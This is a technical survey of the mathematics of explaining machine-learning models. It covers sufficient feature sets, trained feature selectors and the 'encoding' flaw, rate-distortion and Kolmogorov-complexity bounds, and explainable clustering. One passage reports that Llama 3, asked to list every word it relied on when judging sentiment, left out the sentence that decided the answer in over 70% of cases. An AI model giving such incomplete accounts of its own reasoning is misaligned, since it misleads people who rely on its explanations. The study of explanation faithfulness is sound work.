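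Finding the smallest set is very hard in general. With d features, there are 2^d possible sets, and checking even one may require considering an enormous number of combinations of values for the remaining features. Macdonald and colleagues state that when the required probability of preserving the output is at least 1/2 but less than 1, the problem is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines both difficulties.

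They also show that the size of the smallest set is hard to approximate. Reporting all d features overshoots it by a factor of at most d. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any fixed α above zero, which is hardly better when α is small. The proof builds a classifier from a logic puzzle. The classifier outputs 1 if the puzzle's variables solve it or if a long list of extra variables are all 1. The input to explain has every variable set to 1. If the puzzle has a solution, a small set of features keeps the output at 1 with high probability. Otherwise, doing so takes a great many of the extra variables. An algorithm that could estimate the size of the smallest set even roughly would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution, and no one knows a fast way to do that for all puzzles.

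These are worst-case results. Neural networks of moderate size can represent classifiers that encode logic puzzles, but a network trained on photographs may not resemble them. The results rule out only a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every network.

Macdonald and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1. The score sets how much of the pixel's original value is kept, and noise replaces the rest. They then use gradient descent to minimize the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. To avoid running the network on thousands of noisy images, they assume the values at each layer roughly follow a normal distribution and pass only the means and variances forward.

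One test compared RDE with seven other methods, including SHAP and LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear one. The test starts from a random image and restores the original pixels in order of the relevance each method assigns them. If the ranking is good, the classifier's score returns quickly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, distortion fell fastest with RDE. On the colour photographs of STL-10, RDE was best for small sets of pixels, but other methods overtook it for larger ones. The test favours RDE because it measures almost the same quantity that RDE minimizes. The results are averages over only 50 images from each collection.

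The choice of replacement values affects the answer. Suppose all applicants with high income have low debt and all others have high debt. If the replacement values follow this pattern, high income alone guarantees approval. If they don't, the chance of a changed decision is still 3/8, and the explanation must mention both features. The first answer describes the decisions real applicants would get, while the second describes the rule itself and depends partly on combinations of income and debt that the lender never sees.

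Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, stress that noisy images can be unlike anything a network has learned to handle, so an explanation may reflect behaviour that never arises in practice. They suggest filling the gaps with realistic replacements produced by a second network. They used this method on sound to test whether a classifier of musical instruments relied on the magnitude of the frequencies or on their phase (the timing of the waves). For guitars, phase had an importance of 0.999 and magnitude 0.0, and the scores for strings were the reverse. Mallet instruments scored low on both, 0.217 and 0.005, because the penalty on the size of the explanation outweighed the distortion. The researchers note that this penalty may need adjusting from case to case.

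They also developed CartoonX, which selects wavelets instead of pixels because individual pixels mean little to people. Wavelets are building blocks that describe smooth patches and edges at different scales. CartoonX reached lower distortion than the pixel version with fewer components. For a photograph of a snail, the pixel version marked the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX's result indicated that the shell was enough. A sufficient set for the same model and output can therefore be smaller in some units than in others.

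*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, using the features of each item and its neighbours. It looks for a few neighbours and features that preserve the prediction when random values replace everything else. Many earlier methods replaced the rest with a fixed value such as zero, which can make an empty explanation look good because the model sometimes assigns a blank input the right class by accident. In tests on three citation networks and four kinds of model, the empty explanation preserved between 8% and 50% of predictions when zeros were used as the replacement.

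Zorro adds whichever neighbour or feature helps most and stops when the prediction stays the same often enough under random replacement of everything left out. With the threshold at 98%, its explanations preserved the prediction 96% to 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 73% for GNNExplainer, a widely used alternative. The comparison favours Zorro because it optimises this measure directly. It does not optimise for replacing the omitted values with zeros, but it also did well on that test, preserving 87% to 100% of predictions.

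This kind of greedy search may not find the smallest set. For the loan applicant, A, B and D tie at the first step. If the search picks D, it then adds A and B, returning three features when two are enough. Holding more features fixed does not always help either. Fixing the lack of a steady job as well as high income raises the chance of a changed decision from 3/8 to 1/2.

### Selectors trained to maximize information

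All these methods run a new search for every input, which is slow. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) train a single network to choose the features for any input in one pass. In their method, L2X, a selector takes the whole input and picks k features. A predictor then receives only those features, with zeros in place of the others, and estimates the model's output.

The aim is to maximize I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the output. No one can calculate this exactly for a large model, but any predictor Q gives a lower bound:

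I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X_S)]

The two sides are equal when the predictor's probabilities are correct. Training the selector and the predictor together to predict well therefore raises the bound.

To explain a classifier of film reviews, Chen and colleagues selected ten words from each review, out of an average of 231. When they blanked out all the other words, the classifier's label stayed the same more than 90% of the time. People who saw only the ten words chose the same label as the classifier for 84.4% of 500 reviews.

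Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, add a reward for brevity. Their method, VIBI, seeks an explanation T that maximizes

I(T; Y) − β I(X; T)

The first term rewards information about the output, and the second penalizes information about the input. To show why counting words is not enough, the paper compares two explanations of a review, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking", and argues that the first carries more information about the input. This seems backwards, because repeating a word adds little information.

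The objective also makes the output itself the best possible explanation, as in the circular letter. The output is computed from the input, so by the data processing inequality I(T; Y) is at most I(X; T). For β between 0 and 1, the objective therefore can't exceed (1 − β) H(Y), and T = Y reaches that value. Only the rule that T must consist of pieces of the input prevents this choice, and a selector can get around that rule.

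### When the choice of features gives the answer away

If an explanation of the loan model may show only one of the applicant's four features, a selector that has seen all four could show the job status of every approved applicant and the default record of every refused one. The encoding problem is that a reader who knows this policy can tell the decision from which feature is shown, without looking at its value.

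The next table compares this policy with two others. The middle column shows how much information a reader who knows the policy gets about the decision. The last column is based only on the value shown, as if the feature had been picked in advance. It gives the average improvement, in bits, in predicting the decision with the correct probabilities for that value.

| What the explanation shows | Reader knows the policy | Value alone |
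|---|---|---|
| Always the income | 0.106 bits | 0.106 bits |
| Job status if approved, default record if refused | 0.989 bits | 0.106 bits |
| A favourable fact if approved, an unfavourable one if refused | 0.989 bits | 0.459 bits |

The first policy is honest, and its two scores agree. The second conveys the whole decision, but the values it shows are no more informative about the decision than income alone. The third might report "high income" to an approved applicant. This is true and does favour approval, but high income alone gives only a 62.5% chance of approval. The selector used the decision's other causes to choose a fact that matched the outcome.

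The second and third policies both reach the maximum mutual information, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues missed this when they claimed in their Theorem 1 that a selector is optimal exactly when it shows the features whose values make the model's output most probable. The second policy is a counterexample if the explanation reveals which feature it shows, as L2X's masked inputs usually do. It shows some approved applicants that they lack a steady job, which makes approval less likely. The proof fails because it uses probabilities based on the values alone and leaves out the information conveyed by the choice of feature.

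In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that trained selectors can encode the answer in their choice of features. When they had L2X select a single pixel from each MNIST digit, its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's value isn't enough to identify a digit that reliably. The selector had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. They also proved that training rewards this encoding when the input determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and the objective penalizes each selected feature. Under these conditions, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

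To expose encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X (the last column of the table), an evaluator trained on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden, so it cannot learn a code linking the choice of features to the answer. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They then trained their own selector, REAL-X, with a predictor trained the same way as EVAL-X. REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. When two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays, they gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, while L2X came last with 3.57.

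VIBI also trains its two parts together, so the same objection applies to it in principle. The test with film reviews does not rule out this problem in L2X, because a selector that picks positive words whenever the classifier labels a review positive will lead readers to the same label, even if the classifier relied on something else.

A related fault is to leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death in patients with chest pain, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can pick the right image each time and still omit troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether the level was abnormal.

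Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found a single definition for all these cases. Let an explanation show a set of features v with values a. It encodes if, with some positive probability,

P(y | the explanation shows v with values a) ≠ P(y | v has values a)

Learning that the selector chose these features changes the prediction of y, even for someone who already knows the features' values. Here y can be the true label or a model's output, depending on what the explanation is for.

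One example uses three fair coin tosses, a, b and c. The answer y copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, with a 10% chance of error either way. An explanation that shows whichever toss y copies never shows c. For someone who knows only that a = 1, the chance that y = 1 is 70%, because y might be copying b. If they also know that the explanation shows a, they can infer that c = 1, which raises the chance to 90%.

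If a feature set is exactly sufficient, as when high income and low debt force an approval, learning why the selector chose it cannot change the prediction. The choice can still reveal information about features the explanation does not show. Suppose a lender reports "steady job and no default" whenever that forces an approval, and otherwise reports "high income and low debt". An applicant who gets the second explanation can infer that the first did not apply. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this feature leakage and distinguishes it from label leakage, where the choice of features carries information about the answer. The paper reports finding no earlier selection method that could guarantee against misleading selections of this kind.

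Encoding becomes a problem again when an explanation must be too short to be sufficient. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a tight length limit may make that score unattainable. EVAL-X can then rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't, as it does with the third policy in the table. REAL-X has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one patch of an image, it learned to leave out the patch that determined where to look.

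*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown that a method can easily exploit this. The method selects words that are statistically associated with the classifier's prediction for a text, without examining how the classifier used them. These explanations passed as honest under EVAL-X when they contained 10 to 100 words.

The ROAR benchmark, which erases the selected features and retrains the model, fails more badly. In the coin example, erasing the toss that the answer copies leaves nothing that predicts the answer, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score.

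Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which is the EVAL-X score minus a multiple of the information that the choice of features carries about the answer once their values are known. They tested it on images made of four patches, where a colour in one corner determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Always showing the same picture reveals nothing about the label through the choice of picture, but that picture is often the irrelevant one. This explanation scored −0.61 under EVAL-X. Showing the relevant picture while hiding the colour scored better, at −0.41. STRIPE-X left the first score unchanged and lowered the second to −0.87.

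The size of the penalty is a weak point of STRIPE-X. The theorem behind the method shows that a large enough penalty will rank any given non-encoding explanation above any given encoding one, but it does not provide a single penalty that works for every pair. Puli and colleagues used a penalty multiplier of 20 throughout, and they warn that when the multiplier is large, estimation errors can give a non-encoding explanation a poor score.

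They also tested explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. Llama 3 was prompted to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words that mattered, including every word it had used to choose them. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, while an honest explanation scores at least −0.69. A reader of those lists would conclude that only the adjective mattered, and would mispredict the sentiment if the last sentence changed.

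## How much error a short explanation must make

An explanation too short to be sufficient will sometimes mislead its reader about the output. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error possible with a given number of bits. Shannon introduced the theory in 1959, according to *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

Let X be the original, X̂ an imperfect copy, and d(X, X̂) the damage done by using the copy. The rate-distortion function is the least mutual information that any copy with average distortion D or lower can have:

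R(D) = min { I(X; X̂) : E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D }

The simplest case is a single yes/no answer with even odds, where D is the chance that the copy is wrong. Someone who sees the copy is unsure about the original only because the copy may be wrong. For D up to one half, that leaves an uncertainty of at most h(D), the entropy of a yes/no event with probability D. The answer itself has 1 bit of entropy, so the copy must carry at least 1 − h(D) bits. A copy that errs equally often on both answers carries exactly this much, so

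R(D) = 1 − h(D)

### Random yes/no models

A yes/no model of n features amounts to a table of 2^n yes/no answers. If every table is equally likely, an explanation with error D needs about 2^n(1 − h(D)) bits. The earlier count of near-matches to the loan model extends to this case and shows why no scheme can use far fewer bits.

Fewer than 2^(k+1) surrogates have programs of k bits or less, and each is within error D of at most 2^(2^n h(D)) of the 2^(2^n) possible tables. The share of models with a surrogate this short and this accurate is therefore less than

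2^(k + 1 − 2^n(1 − h(D)))

An explanation 11 bits shorter than 2^n(1 − h(D)) is thus possible for fewer than one model in 1,000.

For ten features, the table has 1,024 entries. The middle column below gives the length from the formula. The last column gives the length for a cruder method, which stores part of the table and gives all other inputs the same answer, whichever is right more often.

| Error allowed | Bits needed for a typical model | Bits if part of the table is stored |
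|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 | 1,004 |
| 5% | 731 | 922 |
| 10% | 544 | 819 |
| 25% | 193 | 512 |

Shannon's theory shows that codes close to the lengths in the middle column exist when the table is long. Accepting errors on a tenth of the inputs nearly halves the length of the explanation. But each extra feature doubles the length, and with 20 features, an explanation that is wrong on 5% of inputs needs about 748,000 bits. A code of the minimum length would also be unreadable, so an explanation people can follow would probably have to be longer.

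### A theorem that overstates the error

Rao's Theorem 2.21 makes the much stronger claim that, for a random yes/no model of n features, with probability at least 1 − 2^−n, every surrogate of up to about 2^n − n bits errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. For ten features, that would cover surrogates of up to about 1,014 bits, but according to the table above, roughly 193 bits should be enough for an error of 25%.

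The proof begins correctly. Any fixed surrogate agrees with a random model on half of the inputs on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such a count strays from its average, shows that the chance of agreement on three quarters or more is at most e^(−2^n/8). Rao then adds up this chance over all the surrogates, a step called the union bound. The total is less than

2^(k+1) × e^(−2^n/8) ≈ 2^(k + 1 − 0.18 × 2^n)

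When k is close to 2^n, the first factor grows faster than the second shrinks, so the product does not become tiny, as Rao argues it does. For ten features and 1,014 bits, the proof's upper bound on a probability is 2^830, which is no restriction because a probability is never more than 1.

The cruder method from the table refutes the theorem. With 20 features, a model has 1,048,576 entries. Suppose a surrogate stores 90% of them and refuses every other applicant. It needs about 943,700 bits plus brief instructions, roughly 100,000 bits below Rao's limit. On a random model it errs on about 5% of inputs. Even if it were wrong about every applicant outside the stored part, its error would be only 10%, so the theorem's conclusion is false for every model with 20 features.

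The union bound works when k is less than about 0.18 × 2^n. For ten features, it implies that surrogates of up to 173 bits are almost always wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, which is close to the best possible figure. So random models are hard to explain, as Rao concludes, but the error rises gradually as the explanation gets shorter.

### Models with gradually changing outputs

Many models take numerical inputs and return a number, such as a price or a credit score. A complete table of such a model's inputs and outputs would be infinite, but a reader may need only approximate outputs. Suppose a model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call such a model L-Lipschitz.

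Rao's Theorem 3.2 gives a way to explain any L-Lipschitz model of d variables to within an error δ on every input. The method divides the input space into a grid with m cells along each side, and the surrogate returns the model's output at the centre of the input's cell. No input is more than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). This bound is no more than δ when m is at least L√d/(2δ), and the explanation then lists m^d numbers. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, that means 5 numbers for one variable, 64 for two, 10,000 for four and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

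Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. However, the theorem shows only that a list of this length is enough. A shorter method might exist, and ruling that out requires another counting argument.

*Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) sets out the standard tool, Kolmogorov's metric entropy. The metric entropy of a class of functions is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of at least one of them. A code of k bits can describe at most 2^k functions, so a code that comes within ε of every member needs at least as many bits as the metric entropy.

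A classical construction gives the bound for Lipschitz models:

1. Divide the inputs into m^d cells as before.
2. In each cell, let the output either rise to a peak or fall to a dip with slope L. It is zero on the cell's boundary and L/(2m) above or below zero at the centre.
3. Make this choice separately in every cell. This gives 2^(m^d) different L-Lipschitz models.

Any two of these models differ by L/m at the centre of some cell, so no surrogate can be within less than L/(2m) of both. If there are more models than surrogates, at least one model is left with an error of L/(2m) or more. For surrogates of up to k bits, m only has to be (k + 1)^(1/d), rounded up. Some model therefore forces an error of order

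L × k^(−1/d)

With ten inputs, an explanation method that keeps the error below 0.05L for every such model needs at least 10 billion bits. For the class as a whole, the number of bits must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Rao's own lower bound, Theorem 3.4, states that every k-bit explanation of any L-Lipschitz model has an error of at least order L × 2^(−k/d). A constant model is a counterexample, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and a very short program reproduces it exactly. Requiring the model to change as fast as L allows would not fix the theorem, because a model that returns ten times its first input meets that requirement and can also be reproduced exactly by a very short program.

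Two steps in the proof are wrong. Rao assumes that a k-bit surrogate divides the inputs into at most 2^(k+1) regions and returns a constant in each. As in Theorem 3.11, this bound applies to the number of programs, not to the number of different outputs one program can produce. Rao also treats L as the actual rate at which the output changes within a region, but L is only the maximum rate allowed.

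For the worst model in the class, Rao's bound is true but far too weak. With ten inputs and 1,000 bits, it gives an error on the order of 10^−30 × L, while the construction with peaks and dips gives 0.25L. The bound also does not support the exponential growth that Rao says it confirms. Ignoring constants, it implies that limiting the error to δ requires at least d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows only in proportion to d. For ten inputs and an error of 0.05L, that is 43 bits instead of 10 billion.

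These bounds all concern the largest error on any input, but a reader may care more about the typical error. *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning* (Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender, 2020) gives the corresponding rates for root-mean-square error. For functions of d inputs with j bounded derivatives, the error of the best R-bit codes shrinks roughly as R^(−j/d). Lipschitz functions correspond to j = 1, so for them the rate is no better for average error than for the largest error. The rate improves with smoothness. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many bits when j = 1, but only four times as many when j = 5.

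Those rates apply when the number of inputs is fixed and the error shrinks towards zero. With many inputs and a moderate error, averaging the error helps much more. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) shows that for models with L = 1, under a family of input distributions that includes the normal distribution, the metric entropy at a fixed average error grows as a power of d instead of exponentially.

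A power of d can still be enormous. For normally distributed inputs, a constant has a mean squared error of at most 1, and a polynomial of degree m can reduce this bound to 1/(m + 1), however many inputs there are. With 100 inputs, a linear formula with 101 coefficients can keep the error to at most 0.5. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes a polynomial of degree nine, which has about 4 trillion coefficients.

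### The worst model, the typical model and a trained model

None of these bounds applies directly to a given trained model, because they limit how well one code can serve a whole class of functions. Lanthaler explains that a class with one member has zero metric entropy, since a decoder can have that function built in and return it whatever the message.

Grohs and colleagues show that most members of the class are hard to describe, which is a stronger result than finding one bad case. They construct a probability distribution over the class under which any code fixed in advance has probability zero of compressing a random function faster than the optimal rate. They also bound the probability that R bits are enough to describe a random function to within ε. Below a critical length, each bit removed halves this bound, as in the count for yes/no tables.

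But training does not pick a model at random from such a class. An exact description of a typical yes/no model with 100 features takes about 10^30 bits. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters is described exactly by those parameters, which take 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and the code that runs them. Every yes/no model of 100 features that fits on a computer is therefore extremely unusual. The length of its shortest exact description is its Kolmogorov complexity, which we cannot find by counting the models in the class.

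A decision tree with 15 internal nodes, each testing one of ten yes/no features, takes about 89 bits to specify. By the counting argument, such a tree can imitate fewer than one in a million random models with an error below 31%. Craven and Shavlik's trees were also limited to 15 internal nodes, and they matched the trained networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. The comparison is rough because Craven and Shavlik tested on real data instead of all possible inputs, but their networks were clearly much easier to imitate than random models.

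A rate-distortion curve for one structured source can also look very different from the curve for random tables. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, calculated the curve for a process that emits zeros and ones with complicated long-range patterns. They compressed the last five symbols into a small number of states, measured how much information about the next two symbols was lost, and found that six states were enough to lose none.

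| Number of states | Bits kept about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Going from four states to two saves more than half of the bits and loses little information, but merging those two into one loses all of the information. Still and Crutchfield suggest three states as a good compromise. These bits measure a summary of the model's input, not the length of the model's description, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures. But they show that the loss from simplifying depends heavily on the structure of what is being simplified.

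### When greater accuracy needs no deeper tree

Greater accuracy does not always require a bigger explanation, although the counting bounds suggest that it does. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found this for explanations that are decision trees, with size measured by depth.

In their setting, the model gives yes/no answers, and each node of the tree applies a test from some fixed collection, such as "is income above this threshold?" The collection must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its tests can separate in every possible way. For tests that ask on which side of a straight line a point lies, the VC dimension is 3. Bressan and colleagues proved that exactly one of three things is true of any model and any such collection of tests:

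- For some distribution of inputs, trees built from these tests cannot get arbitrarily close to the model.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- A single depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The theorem rules out everything in between. For example, the required depth cannot grow slowly but without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

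A model that answers "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside illustrates all three cases. If the tests can use only vertical lines, no tree can tell apart two points on the same vertical line, even if one is inside the circle and the other outside. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle with many small straight-edged regions. Bressan and colleagues expect the number of regions to keep growing as the inputs cluster closer to the circle's edge.

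Now suppose no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle. A polygon whose sides lie within the ring separates the "yes" points from the "no" points, and a tree can check its sides one by one. If the ring's width is 10% of the circle's radius, eight sides are enough, and if it is 1%, the polygon needs 23. In either case the tree makes no errors, however the inputs are distributed elsewhere. The same holds for a ball in any number of dimensions, with flat surfaces in place of lines, although the number of surfaces depends on the dimension as well as the gap's relative width.

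The proof depends on whether there is a fixed depth at which, for every distribution, some tree does slightly better than guessing, say with an error of at most 49%. If there isn't, then for each depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth has a higher error. Mixing these distributions, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, gives a single distribution on which any proposed formula for the depth fails.

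If a fixed depth always beats guessing, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory, for any finite set of inputs there is a way to draw trees at random so that each input gets the right answer at least 51% of the time. Because the VC dimension is finite, a majority vote of a limited number of these trees can classify every input correctly, and that number does not depend on how many inputs there are. Attaching the trees end to end produces one larger tree that computes the vote. A large enough sample of inputs extends the result to any distribution.

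The fixed depth may be very large, though, and the theorem is little help with models that have a finite number of yes/no features. A tree of depth n, which can have 2^n leaves, can check all n features, so every such model falls into the third case, including the random tables that need enormous explanations.

A tree of fixed depth can also need more bits as the required accuracy rises. Bressan and colleagues give an example in which the model must tell 0 apart from the positive whole numbers, and each test asks whether the input is between 1 and some limit. Half of the inputs are 0, and larger numbers are increasingly rare. A tree of depth 1, which uses a single test, can reach any desired accuracy, because a high enough limit covers nearly all the positive numbers that occur. But no single tree works for every accuracy, and higher limits take more digits to write down.

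### The price of explaining clusters

Researchers know almost exactly how much error one way of simplifying a clustering can add in the worst case. A clustering program sorts data points into k groups, usually by choosing k centres and assigning each point to the nearest one. The k-medians method minimizes the total distance from the points to their centres, where distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. The k-means method minimizes the total squared straight-line distance. With either method, the boundary between two groups can be hard to describe because it may depend on every feature at once.

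*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed replacing a clustering with a decision tree that has k leaves, one per cluster, and compares a single feature with a threshold at each split. Such a tree uses at most k − 1 features, however many features the data have. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio, over all data sets, of the cost of the best tree clustering to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. Standard tree-building algorithms such as ID3 can do arbitrarily badly by this measure, so the problem needs other methods.

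Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians the price is at most

1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)

The upper bound on the best tree's error is 2 times the optimum for two clusters, about 3.1 times for five, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for 100. For some data sets, every tree's error is at least about ln k times the optimum, where k is the number of clusters. The upper bound is also close to ln k when k is large, so the two bounds nearly coincide.

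A simple algorithm achieves the upper bound on average. It starts with the centres of an ordinary clustering and keeps choosing random thresholds that separate some of them, until every centre has its own leaf. The sum H comes from the risk of cutting a point off from its own centre. Take a point at distance 1 from its centre, with the other k − 1 centres at a much larger distance D, each along a different feature. A random cut separates a centre from the point with probability proportional to the distance between them, so while j distant centres remain, the next cut removes the near one with probability about 1/(jD). If that happens, the point ends up with a centre at distance D, so this stage adds about 1/j to the expected distance between the point and its assigned centre. Adding up the stages gives H. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

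The lower bound uses a centre at the origin, with one nearby point along each feature. Every other centre has a set of features, and the tree can separate that centre from the origin only by cutting along a feature in its set. Each such cut also separates one of the nearby points from the origin, which adds error. Finding a tree with low error therefore means finding a small collection of features that includes at least one from every set, a well-studied problem with known limits. This connection also shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a tree whose error is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's error.

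The random algorithm's guarantee holds on average over its random choices. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same factor when the number of clusters or features is fixed.

The error ratio is much higher for k-means, because squaring the distances means that assigning a point to a distant centre adds far more error. Gupta and colleagues show that the ratio lies between a constant times k and a constant times k ln ln k. *SpEx* (2025) lists the same small gap between the bounds. The ratio is lower when there are few features, and for points in a plane it grows no faster than a power of ln k.

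These are again worst cases. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, cite earlier experiments in which the price of explainability was close to 1 on several real data sets. They tried to explain this by proving a bound for k-medians that depends on how well single features separate the clusters. They score each pair of clusters by the feature that best separates the two centres, measuring the separation in units of that feature's average spread. The data set's score is the lowest score of any pair.

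For five equally common clusters with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, the formula guarantees a price of explainability of at most 2.8 when the score is 20, 1.27 when it is 40 and 1.004 when it is 80. The guarantee for arbitrary data is 3.1, so the new bound is lower only when the clusters are very far apart. It shows that the price can be near 1 for easy data, but it probably still overstates the price for many real data sets.

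Fleissner and colleagues also warn that a tree can put almost every point in the right cluster and still have a high cost. In adapted versions of the known worst cases for k-medians, the share of misplaced points shrinks towards zero as the number of clusters, k, grows, yet the price of explainability still grows in proportion to ln k. The few misplaced points are so far from their new centres that they account for most of the cost. Such a tree would have nearly perfect fidelity.

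A less restricted tree can reduce the error. Fleissner and colleagues cite experiments and proofs that extra leaves help. *SpEx* describes an extended kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but notes that the result is arguably less explainable.

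## Description length: can an exact explanation be shorter than the model?

Counting bounds apply to whole classes of models, but a bank that has to explain its credit model has only one. For a single model f, the formal definition of Kolmogorov complexity is

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }

U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching computers changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the model. This change matters little for large models, but for the loan model, whose full table of decisions takes only 16 bits, the constant could easily exceed the length being measured.

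No algorithm can calculate K for every model. The length of any program that computes f is an upper bound on K(f), but a shorter program may exist.

### A gap in complexity guarantees one error

Rao's Theorem 2.17, the complexity gap theorem, states that if a surrogate g is simpler than the model f, with K(g) < K(f) − c for some constant c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) would be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

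The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition, because two functions with different complexities can't be the same function. The proof doesn't use the constant c, and the same reasoning shows that a surrogate more complex than the model must also differ from it.

One differing input may be a very small loss. Suppose a model with 100 yes/no features approves applicants with high income and low debt, and also approves one other applicant, whose 100 answers match a randomly chosen password. Describing the password takes about 100 bits, so the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" is about 100 bits simpler than the model. Yet the rule is wrong on only one of roughly 10^30 possible inputs. By contrast, the rule "do the opposite of the model" has nearly the same complexity as the model and is wrong on every input. The size of the complexity gap therefore doesn't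 determine how often a surrogate errs. (An auditor looking for a hidden back door would still care a great deal about the password.)

By Rao's Theorem 2.18, a simpler surrogate's largest error is at least the smallest possible distance between an output of the model and any other value. For a yes/no model, this means the surrogate gets at least one decision wrong. If the model can return any real number, that distance is zero, so the theorem guarantees no positive minimum error.

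### Inputs that never occur

According to the stronger Lemma 2.15, every surrogate simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This is false if the model is complicated only on inputs that never occur.

Suppose a credit model has 20 yes/no features, one of which records whether the applicant is under 18. It approves adults if they have high income and low debt. For minors, it follows a random table with 524,288 entries, one for each combination of the other 19 features. If the bank never accepts applications from minors, the short rule for adults has an average error of zero, although its description is about 524,000 bits shorter than the model's.

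Rao's proof does cover inputs that never occur. It replaces f with a model f′ that matches f on the inputs that do occur and follows some simple rule elsewhere. Rao argues that if f′ were simple, f′ and a list of corrections would together describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, which is impossible. But the corrections can be almost as long as the description of f, as in the example, where they are the random table.

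An explanation with zero average error needs only as many bits as the simplest function that agrees with the model on every input that can occur, which can be far fewer than K(f). Rao's Theorem 2.16, which puts the length of a perfect explanation at exactly K(f), relies on the lemma. The theorem holds for the largest error on any input, but it holds for the average error only if every input has some chance of occurring.

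An exact explanation of an image classifier has to cover every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. An explanation that only has to be accurate for photographs might be much shorter.

### A model's file and its complexity

A saved network and the code that runs it form a program for the model, so their combined size is an upper limit on K, though K may be much smaller.

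A network can learn a board game by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Its training then depends only on the rules of the game, the training code and a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If the computer's arithmetic is reproducible, running the code again with the same seed recreates the network exactly. Suppose the rules, code and seed take up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and the finished network has 50 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 800 million bits. The network's complexity is then at most about a thousandth of its file size.

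This script is a short and exact description of the network, but it isn't an explanation. A player who wanted to know why the network gave up a knight would have to repeat the whole training run, which would only reproduce the same unexplained network. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes the related oddity that, by the standard measures, deterministic computation can't meaningfully add information, yet self-play produces sophisticated strategies from the rules of a game.

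An exact explanation can therefore be much shorter than the model's file, which is consistent with the complexity gap theorem. For the self-play network, the theorem can't rule out any length above about 800,000 bits.

The script for a language model would also have to contain the training text, unless the reader already had it. That text can take up more space than the network, which would make the script longer than the network it describes.

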